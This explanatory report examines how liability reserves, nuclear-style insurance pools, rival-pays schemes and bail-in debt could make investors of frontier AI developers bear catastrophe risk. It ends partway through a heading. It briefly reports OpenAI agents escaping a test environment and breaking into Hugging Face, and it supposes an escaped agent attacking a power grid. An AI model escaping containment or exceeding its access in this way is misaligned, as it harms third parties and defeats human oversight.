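# Financial instruments that would make investors bear AI catastrophe risk

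## What investors can lose today, and what is left uncovered

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They raise money from shareholders, who own part of the business, and from creditors, who lend to it. Both groups profit when the models sell, but if a model caused a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, they would pay for only a small part of the damage, because the law limits their losses to the money they put in. Economists had already found the same mismatch in nuclear power and banking, and several existing instruments shift more of a rare, very large loss onto investors. Four of them are candidates for AI: liability reserves, bail-in debt, contingent convertible bonds and catastrophe bonds.

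Limited liability caps investors' losses, because shareholders do not owe the company's debts. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares can lose $1,000, but if the company goes bankrupt owing billions, its creditors can't take the shareholder's house. Lenders, similarly, can lose only what they lent. Without limited liability, few people would buy shares in an airline, since one crash could ruin them personally. Courts can set the rule aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they rarely do.

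The cap on investors' losses hardly matters for everyday accidents, because the company can pay for the harm. It matters for tail risks, which are small chances of very large losses. Once the harm exceeds everything the company owns, the rest of the loss falls on the victims, or on taxpayers if a government steps in. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality. They use "moral hazard" for the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss.

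### A $1 trillion firm and a $100 trillion accident

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to go ahead with a project, such as releasing a new model. With probability 99%, the project works and adds $200 billion to the firm's value. With probability 1%, it causes $100 trillion of harm, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. In that case the victims sue, the firm hands over everything it has, and its shares become worthless. These numbers are illustrative.

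The expected result is each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. For the shareholders, in billions of dollars:

- Success: 0.99 × 200 = +198
- Disaster: 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10
- Expected result: 198 − 10 = **+188**

For society as a whole the gain is the same, but the loss is now the full $100 trillion, or 100,000 billion:

- Success: 0.99 × 200 = +198
- Disaster: 0.01 × (−100,000) = −1,000
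- Expected result: 198 − 1,000 = **−802**

The two answers differ by $990 billion, which is the externality. The victims suffer $100 trillion of harm and recover $1 trillion, so $99 trillion stays uncovered, and 1% of that is $990 billion. The shareholders could agree with every number in society's calculation and, without any malice, still vote for the project.

If the accident were ten times worse, society's expected loss would grow to about $9.8 trillion, while shareholders' expected gain would stay at $188 billion. Society breaks even when the chance of disaster is about 0.2% (200 ÷ 100,200), and shareholders break even at about 16.7% (200 ÷ 1,200). Between those two probabilities, the project has a positive expected value for shareholders but a negative one for society.

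Shareholders also have too little incentive to pay for safety. Suppose a further round of testing would halve the chance of disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected result would improve by $501 billion, from −$802 billion to −$301 billion, but the shareholders' would improve by only $6 billion, from $188 billion to $194 billion. They would therefore refuse to pay $10 billion for the testing, although it is worth about fifty times that to society.

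At a 1% chance of disaster, investors would need to have $19.8 trillion at stake before they turned the project down, because 1% of that sum cancels the $198 billion of expected gain. Apple, the most valuable company in the S&P 500, was worth $5.1 trillion in November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. So an instrument that puts a few billion dollars more at risk would not reverse a decision like this one through its size alone.

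The example leaves out the other shares that most shareholders own, which would also fall in a $100 trillion disaster. A pension fund that holds the whole market should therefore dislike this project, though managers whose pay depends on one firm's share price have less reason to. The example also measures all harm in money, so it can't account for human extinction, after which no one would be left to receive a payment.

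### Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that are "judgment proof", by which he meant unable to pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will behave as if the harm were $30,000. Shavell found that such parties take up risky activities they should avoid, and take too little care once they have started. His example was an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

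In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm L, which is greater than the firm's assets, y. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A firm that must pay for any accident it causes, and that considers only its expected costs, minimises x + p(x)y instead, because it can pay at most y. It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough, it takes none.

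The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the accidents it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing. This gives firms a stronger incentive to be careful, and Shavell found that they would then take the right amount of care even with assets somewhat below the possible harm. In the $1 trillion example, suppose a court treated the extra testing as the minimum standard. Shareholders would then pay up to $11 billion for the testing instead of $6 billion, because it would protect them from the victims' claim. That is still far less than $501 billion, and the stronger incentive depends on the court knowing what proper care looks like for a technology this new. If the disaster happens anyway, the victims of a firm that did the testing collect nothing from it.

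Shavell explained why firms don't buy enough insurance to close the gap. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else, so it is rational to buy less cover or none.

A government could require firms to buy insurance. In Shavell's model, this leads firms to take the right amount of care if the insurer can observe their precautions and charge careless firms more. Otherwise the insurer has to charge every firm the same, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell imagined a utility with $200 million of its own and a compulsory $1 billion policy. It might skip inspections and staff training that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at risk.

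LawAI, a legal research institute, is more hopeful about insurers and compares them with a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. Each homeowner ignores the protection that a fireproof house gives the neighbours, but the insurer benefits from it. How well the analogy applies to AI depends on whether an insurer can inspect how a laboratory trains and contains its models, which looks harder than checking a house for fire-resistant walls.

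### Two jobs, four instruments

An instrument can compensate victims, make the developer more careful, or both. Shavell distinguished these effects with examples: a public fund, or insurance that victims buy for themselves, compensates the injured without changing the injurer's incentives, while the threat of prison may improve behaviour but compensates nobody. The table sorts the four instruments with both effects in mind, and its last column covers the effect on the developer's care.

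| Instrument | Who loses | When | The developer's own exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability reserve: money, insurance or a guarantee that a firm must keep available for victims | Shareholders, or an insurer or guarantor | When victims win compensation | Rises if the firm's own money is at stake; can fall if an insurer pays |
| Bail-in debt: debt that an authority may cancel or turn into shares | Creditors, after shareholders | When the firm fails | Rises if lenders charge riskier developers more |
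| Contingent convertible bond (CoCo): a bond that converts into shares or loses value automatically | Creditors, and shareholders too if the bond becomes new shares | When a condition in the contract comes true | Rises if new shares dilute the old ones; falls if the debt simply disappears |
| Catastrophe bond: a high-yield bond whose buyers lose principal in a defined disaster | Outside buyers | When the disaster occurs | Falls, unless safer developers pay less for the cover |

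With catastrophe bonds, a separate company holds the investors' money, so it is available to victims when a catastrophe happens. But the developer has passed some of its risk to those investors and may become less careful. Cancelling debt has nearly the opposite effects. It gives lenders a reason to monitor the developer, but it provides no new money. Victims gain only because fewer creditors compete with them for the firm's remaining assets.

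### The gap in late 2026

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a company makes before listing its shares in the United States. In a passage that National Law Review quotes, it told investors that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. It also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and warned of significant uninsured losses.

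People who sell insurance agree with Anthropic on this point. Their agreement matters because companies list every danger they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, on how common long risk sections are.

The listing went ahead on 19 November. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $107.3 billion, including a private placement, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the company was worth about $1.27 trillion counting only shares outstanding, or $1.75 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares that employees and others have yet to receive. The firm in the worked example is a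 little smaller than Anthropic.

Shareholders could lose all of that value, but victims could not collect it, because the share price depends on future profits that a catastrophe would destroy. Cash is a better guide to what a court could distribute to victims. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's money on hand before the listing at $131 billion. Adding the $107 billion gives about $240 billion before fees and spending, or about a quarter of one percent of a $100 trillion harm. Other parties also have claims on the company. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports computing commitments of nearly $900 billion. The worked example therefore overstated what victims could recover, since it gave them the firm's entire value.

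The people who control an AI company may also bear only a small part of the loss when its shares fall. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, The Korea Times reports, but control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a special share that carries no economic rights. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The trustees have nothing to gain from a reckless release, which may help, but larger losses for shareholders would not affect them directly. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct. That duty might influence its decisions, but it does not increase the amount victims could recover.

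Insurance adds very little cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Insurers who specialise in AI told the Journal that the largest developers are building up potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that these companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells cover and so has an interest in the shortage, but Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement also suggests that cover is limited. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, which was thirty times Munich Re's limit but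 far smaller than the losses from a catastrophe.

Insurers have been excluding AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, whose standard forms much of the American industry uses, has introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, one removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, and another removes coverage for injury and damage under the part of the policy that covers a company's finished products. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed across 49 states by mid-2026. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation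 and Adoption* (Allen 2026) focuses on how the retreat affects businesses that want to use AI, and the broker Marsh has called the exclusions a "backward step". The exclusions also affect people injured by AI systems, because the business they sue may have no insurance to cover the claim.

Even where policies don't mention AI, the victim's insurer may pay for harm that an AI developer caused. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that a victim's own cyber policy may well cover an attack of this kind. The developer's cyber policy might not, unless it covers "system failure" and the facts fit the definition, and its professional cover would generally require a wrongful act by the company. The externality would then remain, with the cost falling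 on the victim's insurer instead of the victim.

From January 2027, Cowbell, an American insurer, will sell a new policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. A study by the economist Martin Eling, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, finds that insurers can handle AI errors with clear causes and modest losses, but will struggle with failures that hit many organisations at once and with extreme events that have little precedent. Eling suggests tools that pass risk to the capital markets could become increasingly important alongside insurance.

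That market does not exist yet for frontier models. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have issued a bond that covers harm done by a frontier model. Ordinary debt may be coming, though. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC around the time of the listing that the company hopes to earn an investment-grade credit rating and would like to borrow at some point, The Korea Times reported. Any bail-in or conversion clause would have to be written into a lender's contract.

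## Setting a mandatory liability reserve

Nearly every US state requires car owners to have liability insurance, which serves as a small liability reserve. To require a reserve from frontier developers, lawmakers would have to decide which harms a developer must pay for, how much money must be available, what form the money takes and who checks on it. The United States settled these questions for nuclear power decades ago, and several proposals for AI borrow from that system.

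### How the nuclear industry covers an accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not sell enough cover for reactor accidents and utilities were reluctant to build reactors without it. The Act sets the order in which money reaches victims. The current amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

1. The owner of the damaged plant claims on its own insurance. Each site with a large reactor must carry $500 million of liability cover, the most that private insurers offer. The figure was $450 million until January 2024.
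2. If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all large reactors in the country pay, including those who had nothing to do with the accident. They owe up to $158 million per reactor for each accident, but no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. With about 95 reactors, this raises about $15 billion. The NRC can add 5% if claims and legal costs outrun the total, which would bring the money from insurance and owners to about $16.3 billion.
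3. If that runs out, the owners owe nothing more. Congress has undertaken to review the accident and decide what further compensation to provide, but it has not committed any amount.

Insurers call the owners' payments retrospective premiums, because the owners pay for the cover after the loss. Each owner must show the NRC every year that it could pay an instalment, for example with a bank's letter of credit, money in escrow or accounts showing enough cash flow, but it doesn't have to set aside the full $158 million. At $24.7 million a year, an owner would need more than six years to pay its full share, so victims might have to wait unless someone lent against the future payments.

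After a serious release of radiation, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, and victims don't have to prove it was careless. The insurance also covers suppliers and contractors, so a victim can collect from the same money whoever was at fault.

American nuclear insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. No accident has yet led to retrospective premiums, so the larger part of the scheme is untested. The scheme may also be too small. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the compensation owed after the Fukushima accident at ¥7.9 trillion, or nearly $70 billion, which is more than four times what Price-Anderson would provide.

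### Which harms the developer owes for

A reserve pays out only when someone is legally liable, and the law on AI liability is unclear. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle whether the company that built a rogue agent or the business that deployed it has to pay, or how careful each must be. A victim who has to prove carelessness also needs evidence of how the developer trained and tested the model, most of which is inside the company.

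In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a model bill that would remove this burden. The bill would impose strict liability, so a victim would only have to show that the model caused the harm. It would apply only to catastrophes caused by general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months.

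If several frontier developers helped develop the model, a victim could recover the whole sum from any one of them, and the developers would split it according to how much each contributed to the harm. Businesses that deploy the model would owe nothing under the bill, and a developer could not use a contract to make them pay its share. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

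Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, follows nuclear law more closely. He proposes that developers carry limited, strict and exclusive liability for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences. "Limited" means the liability is capped, and "exclusive" means only the developer pays, even if a customer's mistake contributed. Lawmakers could define an occurrence by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure or the type of threat, such as a biological weapon. His definition also includes events that could easily have caused a catastrophe, which is relevant to proposals to punish near misses.

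Trout's version would be easier to insure, because the insurer would know the most it could owe and would face only one set of lawsuits. The institute's bill keeps negligence and product liability claims alongside the new one, and its summary contains no cap. Victims of a very large disaster would do better without a cap, but only if the developer had the money. The summary also contains no insurance or reserve requirement, so victims of the $100 trillion accident described earlier could win every case and still collect almost nothing.

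Strict liability without a reserve may improve safety less than a negligence rule. In Shavell's model, negligence gave judgment-proof firms a stronger incentive to take care. A reserve narrows the difference, because a firm that can pay damages has good reason to take care under either rule.

### How much must be available

If regulators based the reserve on the coverage insurers currently sell, it would be very low. Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models is $50 million, while *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion.

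Regulators could instead base the reserve on the estimated harm from a hypothetical disaster. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. A regulator might, for example, specify an attack on a regional power grid by an escaped AI agent and ask insurers to estimate the claims. The regulator could then size the reserve even if no such attack has happened, but would learn little about how likely one is.

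Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits a developer's liability, so victims would be better off with a liability cap set well above what the developer could pay and compulsory insurance up to that cap. He adds that a cap much above, for example, $200 billion would probably only make developers do less, without making them more careful.

That example has aged badly. In 2024 no company devoted mainly to building AI models was worth $200 billion. By late 2026 Anthropic had about $240 billion in cash, so a $200 billion cap would spare its shareholders a loss that they now bear. In the earlier example, with no cap, the shareholders of the $1 trillion firm expected to gain $188 billion from a project with a 1% chance of disaster. Suppose the law caps liability at $200 billion and makes the firm insure all of it:

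- The policy costs $2 billion if the insurer charges exactly the expected loss (1% of 200).
- After a disaster the insurer pays, and the firm keeps its $1 trillion.
- The shareholders' expected gain rises to **$196 billion** (198 − 2).
- Testing that halves the risk is now worth $2 billion to them, where it was worth $6 billion before. They save $1 billion on the policy and gain $1 billion from the better chance of success.

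This kind of reserve would guarantee victims $200 billion, but it would also make shareholders keener on a project that costs society $802 billion on average. In reality, the firm would probably lose much of its value after such a disaster, as customers left and governments shut its models down, but the firm would not be paying the victims. A lawmaker could avoid the problem by setting the cap far above the developer's own value, or by making the developer pay a large first share of any claim before the insurer pays.

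Trout's worry that developers would do less is also weaker than it looks. He wants to keep premiums affordable because frontier AI may bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them, but in the example, doing less is the right outcome. Nobody knows whether real projects resemble the one in the example, so nobody knows whether a cap does society more harm than good.

### What form the money takes

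Cash in a trust is the safest form of reserve for victims. A trustee holds it in government bonds, and neither the developer nor its other creditors can take it. If the cash comes from money the developer already had, shareholders are no more exposed than before, because they would have lost that money in a disaster anyway. But the developer can't spend it in the meantime, which matters for a company like Anthropic that has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing.

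A surety bond costs less up front. A surety company promises to pay up to a set amount, charges the firm a yearly fee, and recovers from the firm whatever it pays out. Because the firm ultimately owes the money, it still has a reason to be careful.

The best evidence on bonds comes from Texas, which in the early 2000s began requiring every oil and gas operator to post one. Before then, many small operators could go bankrupt and leave their wells for the state to plug. Under the standard scale, a company with ten wells or fewer needed a $25,000 bond, and one with a hundred or more needed $250,000. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses state records to show that about 6% of operators left the industry immediately when the rule took effect, mostly small ones with poor environmental records. Oil production fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms. Environmental damage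 fell sharply, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

This is encouraging about the mechanism for AI, but less so about the scale. A surety could inspect a well, estimate the cost of plugging it and charge a careless operator more. The bonds were also close in size to the damage they covered, while any bond a surety would write for a frontier developer would cover only a tiny fraction of the losses from a catastrophe.

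Liability insurance shifts the loss to someone else, so Trout has to explain how it could improve safety. He gives several reasons for making it compulsory. Liability alone does too little to make developers careful if they couldn't pay the full damages. The developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, and a premium makes it pay now for a risk it would otherwise give too little weight. Compulsory cover also keeps insurers from ending up with only the riskiest customers.

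The working paper *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes adding two sources of money to compulsory private insurance. An industry-run pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure tail risks by paying insurers back for very large claims. Taxpayers would therefore bear the largest losses, which developers already have too little reason to prevent. Under the Price-Anderson nuclear scheme, by contrast, rival reactor owners pay for large accidents before Congress considers paying anything.

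Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, one of Stetler's precedents, the Treasury pays 80% of what insurers owe above their own deductibles once losses are large enough, and it charges no premium in advance. A programme for AI could charge a premium, and Trout has proposed a fee for government cover. Federal reinsurance would compensate victims, but it would not change the developer's incentives unless it charged a fee that varied with risk.

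### When the guarantor is the firm itself

A regulator might be tempted to accept a large parent company's promise to cover losses. Alphabet, for example, owns Google's AI laboratory and could cover a loss that would bankrupt an independent developer.

In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Some federal appeals courts had already taken this view, so the ruling changed the law for only some companies. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared the companies it affected with those it didn't, and found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. The plants were spending less on pollution control, and there was little sign that they were producing more.

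So companies respond to parent liability, and a developer could escape some liability by training or running its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets. A compulsory parent guarantee would prevent this. But Akey and Appel measured a modest effect, and they studied pollution that happens every year. Managers may respond less to a disaster they have never seen.

A guarantee's value also depends on whether the guarantor is solvent when payment is due. American coal companies must promise to restore the land they mine, and some states let financially strong companies back that promise with only their own balance sheets, a practice called self-bonding. Between August 2015 and April 2016, three of the largest companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy as coal prices fell. Wyoming held $411 million in self-bonds from Alpha and settled for a priority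 claim of $61 million in the bankruptcy. It accepted $75 million against Arch's $486 million, which was also about 15% of the amount promised.

Wyoming avoided the worst outcome because Arch and Peabody bought outside bonds when they left bankruptcy. The US Government Accountability Office still recommended in 2018 that Congress end self-bonding. All three companies had passed tests of their financial strength, but the tests were based on past accounts, and the companies weakened at the same time. A frontier developer's guarantee would be even weaker, because the accident itself would destroy much of the value behind it. The same objection applies to a captive insurer, an insurance company that the developer owns.

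### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe it could not pay for, all the others would have to cover the shortfall. He models this on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. A formula would set each firm's share according to its riskiness, using inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI.

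Suppose four developers have risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10. The one with a score of 40 causes a disaster and leaves $60 billion unpaid. The other scores add up to 60, so the remaining firms owe $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion.

Each firm would then lose money from its competitors' accidents, which Friedman expects to change how firms treat one another. They might agree on safety standards, pay for outside audits or share tools for controlling AI systems, which a single firm otherwise has little reason to give away. He suggests that Congress include an antitrust exemption to make this legal. Firms might also insure one another, as many large American law firms do.

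The reserve could create moral hazard, since a reckless firm would know that its rivals will pay. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only once the firm that caused the harm has nothing left, so its own shareholders lose everything first. He hesitates because a bankrupt laboratory might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or might end up with a worse owner. He also considers a fixed dollar threshold, a percentage of what the firm could pay or a decision by a regulator, and he would treat the rivals' payments as loans that the firm must repay. Any remaining moral hazard gives rivals more reason to watch one another, whereas today the victims bear the loss.

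Friedman's formula needs more work because it bases each developer's share on computing power, parameters and revenue, which measure only the developer's size. A firm that doubled its spending on safety tests would owe the same share, so developers would have more reason to shrink than to take care. Adding inspection results to the formula would fix this, but would require someone to carry out the inspections.

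The small number of firms is harder to fix. The operators of about 95 reactors help cover the damage from an accident at any one American nuclear plant. If there were six frontier AI developers and one caused $200 billion of harm that it couldn't pay for, the other five would owe $40 billion each on average. Such a disaster would probably also lower the value of every AI company at once, and lenders might refuse to lend to them just as the payments fell due.

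*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, an insurance company owned by its customers. Because frontier developers' own money would be at stake, the mutual would enforce standards, review incidents among its members and pool safety research. The paper argues that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so nobody investigates what went wrong. Kvist co-founded an AI insurance company and has an interest in the market's growth.

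For about 170 years, shipowners have insured one another against claims that ordinary insurers would not cover, and their clubs now cover over 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But those clubs insure many thousands of ships, and one sinking does not lower the value of the rest. A mutual of a few AI developers would have to buy reinsurance or raise money from outside investors before it could pay a very large claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's blueprint for an AI insurance industry, lists a developer mutual among the tools that catastrophic risks may need, along with catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

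The proposals differ most in whether any money has to exist before the accident.

| Proposal | Who pays first | Who pays if that is not enough | Money required in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson (nuclear, in force) | The plant's insurer | All reactor owners, then possibly Congress | Yes, $500 million of insurance per site |
| Trout | The developer's insurer, up to a cap | Possibly government | Yes, compulsory insurance |
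| Stetler | Private insurers and an industry pool | Federal reinsurance | Yes, compulsory insurance |
| Friedman | The developer that caused the harm | All other frontier developers | No, unless firms choose to pool |
| Dattani | A mutual insurer | Outside reinsurers, if the mutual finds any | Yes, from its members |
| Future of Life Institute | The developer that caused the harm | Any other frontier developer liable for the same model | No |

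Neither Friedman's scheme nor the institute's bill requires money up front, but they combine the last two columns differently. Friedman's scheme creates a new source of payment when a developer fails, but it depends on other laws to decide who was liable. Friedman says it would lose its force if courts rarely held firms liable. The institute's bill would make it much easier to hold firms liable, so lawmakers could use the two together.

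### Who checks

Someone must confirm that the reserve exists. In the nuclear industry, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this by having reactor owners submit evidence each year that they can pay. Checking whether an AI developer is careful takes much more skill than checking that it has a reserve.

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells liability cover to reactor owners, sends its own engineers to inspect plants and shares its recommendations with the plants. Trout explains that insurers in most industries do less because competitors can copy their safety advice for free and customers who dislike it can leave. Neither problem arises if one pool covers everybody and the law requires the cover. Such a pool could also fund research that benefits the whole industry, like the neighbourhood fire insurer in LawAI's comparison. A monopoly might overcharge, so Trout proposes regulating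 premiums or encouraging a mutual to compete.

Nuclear operators also send experts to review one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up after Three Mile Island. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. INPO usually keeps its findings private, but when one utility ignored its warnings, it passed them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

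A member of INPO's advisory board argues in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that AI companies should build something similar. He recognises that they would be reluctant to lend key engineers to a body that inspects their competitors, so he suggests that it hire its own. He also thinks that self-regulation works when firms fear stricter government regulation otherwise, and that Washington may no longer be able to make that threat believable. Trout lists the same threat among the reasons INPO succeeded, so his hopes for an AI version depend partly on a condition that may no longer hold.

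AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises plans to have independent verification organisations certify AI developers, because the certifier loses nothing if it is wrong. Car insurers, by contrast, fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, and they want accurate ratings because they pay when a car injures someone. Compulsory liability insurance would give AI insurers the same incentive to check developers accurately. Hindustan Times reports that insurers already do a limited, informal version of this, often testing a model in simulations before they sell a policy.

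The comparison with cars works best for frequent accidents. A car insurer that misjudges a risk finds out within a year or two, but an insurer of AI catastrophes could misjudge the risk and collect premiums for decades, and it might be bankrupt by the time anyone could show that it was wrong.

### Objections to compulsory reserves

A reserve ties up money that developers could put to better use. If investors expect 10% a year from an AI company and government bonds pay 4%, keeping $200 billion in trust costs about $12 billion a year, some of which might otherwise have funded safety research. Retrospective premiums avoid nearly all of this cost, which is a large part of their appeal to reactor owners, but they make victims depend on companies that the same disaster may have weakened. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a modest cash reserve and making rival developers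 contribute to losses above it. It could also lower the cash requirement for developers that pass inspections, which would give them a financial reason to be careful.

Critics also fear that a reserve would shut out small firms. The Texas rule did, and Boomhower's results suggest that this was largely a benefit, since the operators who left had caused more than their share of the damage. Trout accepts that liability raises a barrier to entry but argues that the industry would be concentrated anyway, because so few companies can afford to build frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's threshold of 10²⁶ operations spares university researchers and ordinary startups. But any threshold based on computing power will miss a small developer that finds a way to build a dangerous model with less of it, and small developers are the least able to pay. Price-Anderson sets lower insurance requirements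 for small reactors and exempts them from the retrospective premiums. That works because a small reactor usually holds less radioactive material, but computing power is a less reliable guide to danger.

Liability caps have long drawn objections in nuclear power because an operator whose liability stops at a fixed amount receives free protection above it. Dubin and Rothwell estimated in 1990 that this protection was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. These estimates are so far apart that it is hard to know whether the subsidy is large enough to influence what gets built. Estimates for AI would vary even more, because there is no agreement on how likely a catastrophe is.

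Trout replies that judgment-proof firms already enjoy this subsidy, since bankruptcy caps what they pay. That is correct for a developer with few assets, but the law would add a subsidy for one worth more than the cap, as in the example of the $1 trillion firm. A cap tied to the developer's market value would deal with this better than a fixed sum, and the law could adjust it every year.

### Liability policy in Washington since October 2026

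Neither party in Washington appears to have made a reserve a priority, though both have become more open to liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak for the government to enforce these demands.

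Democrats have concentrated on making it easier to sue. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties bring cases against AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a bill with a similar aim, the AI Agent Accountability Act. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that both bills would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents. That would help someone in Hugging Face's position after the July break-in, but it would do little for the victims of an engineered virus, and a right to sue doesn't ensure that the developer has the money to pay damages.

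Federal law could also take claims away, because most US liability law is state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill in October. Under this draft, the government could, with a judge's approval, block a model that posed an immediate danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The bill would also override certain state laws, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's description of the bill covers testing, transparency, independent evaluation and security but does not mention insurance or reserves. If a federal law displaced state claims without creating a federal one, there would be fewer debts for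 a reserve to pay.

Some industry officials want the government to provide a liability backstop, Hindustan Times reports. Taxpayers would then carry the largest losses, as in Stetler's scheme, but developers might not have to buy private insurance first. Price-Anderson limited the nuclear industry's liability in return for requiring it to buy insurance, whereas a backstop on its own would protect AI companies without that requirement.

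The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027, while Donald Trump remains president, so Crowell & Moring think it uncertain what could become law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a business group, the Leadership Now Project, has asked for AI liability rules and mandatory incident reporting. They also report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on the safety of advanced models, so that it overrides only less strict state laws. Stricter state laws would then remain in force, and states could try a reserve requirement before Congress does, as Texas did with its oil wells.

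## Bail-in debt and contingent convertible bonds

A reserve ties up money that a developer would rather spend. Banks made a similar complaint about holding more capital after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when governments had used public money to rescue many of them. Regulators accepted a cheaper way to absorb losses, in which banks could borrow and spend as usual but some of their lenders would lose money if the bank got into trouble. An authority decides when holders of bail-in debt take losses, usually once the bank is failing. Holders of contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos, take losses automatically when a condition in the contract is met, ideally while the bank can still recover.

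### How a failing bank's losses reach its lenders

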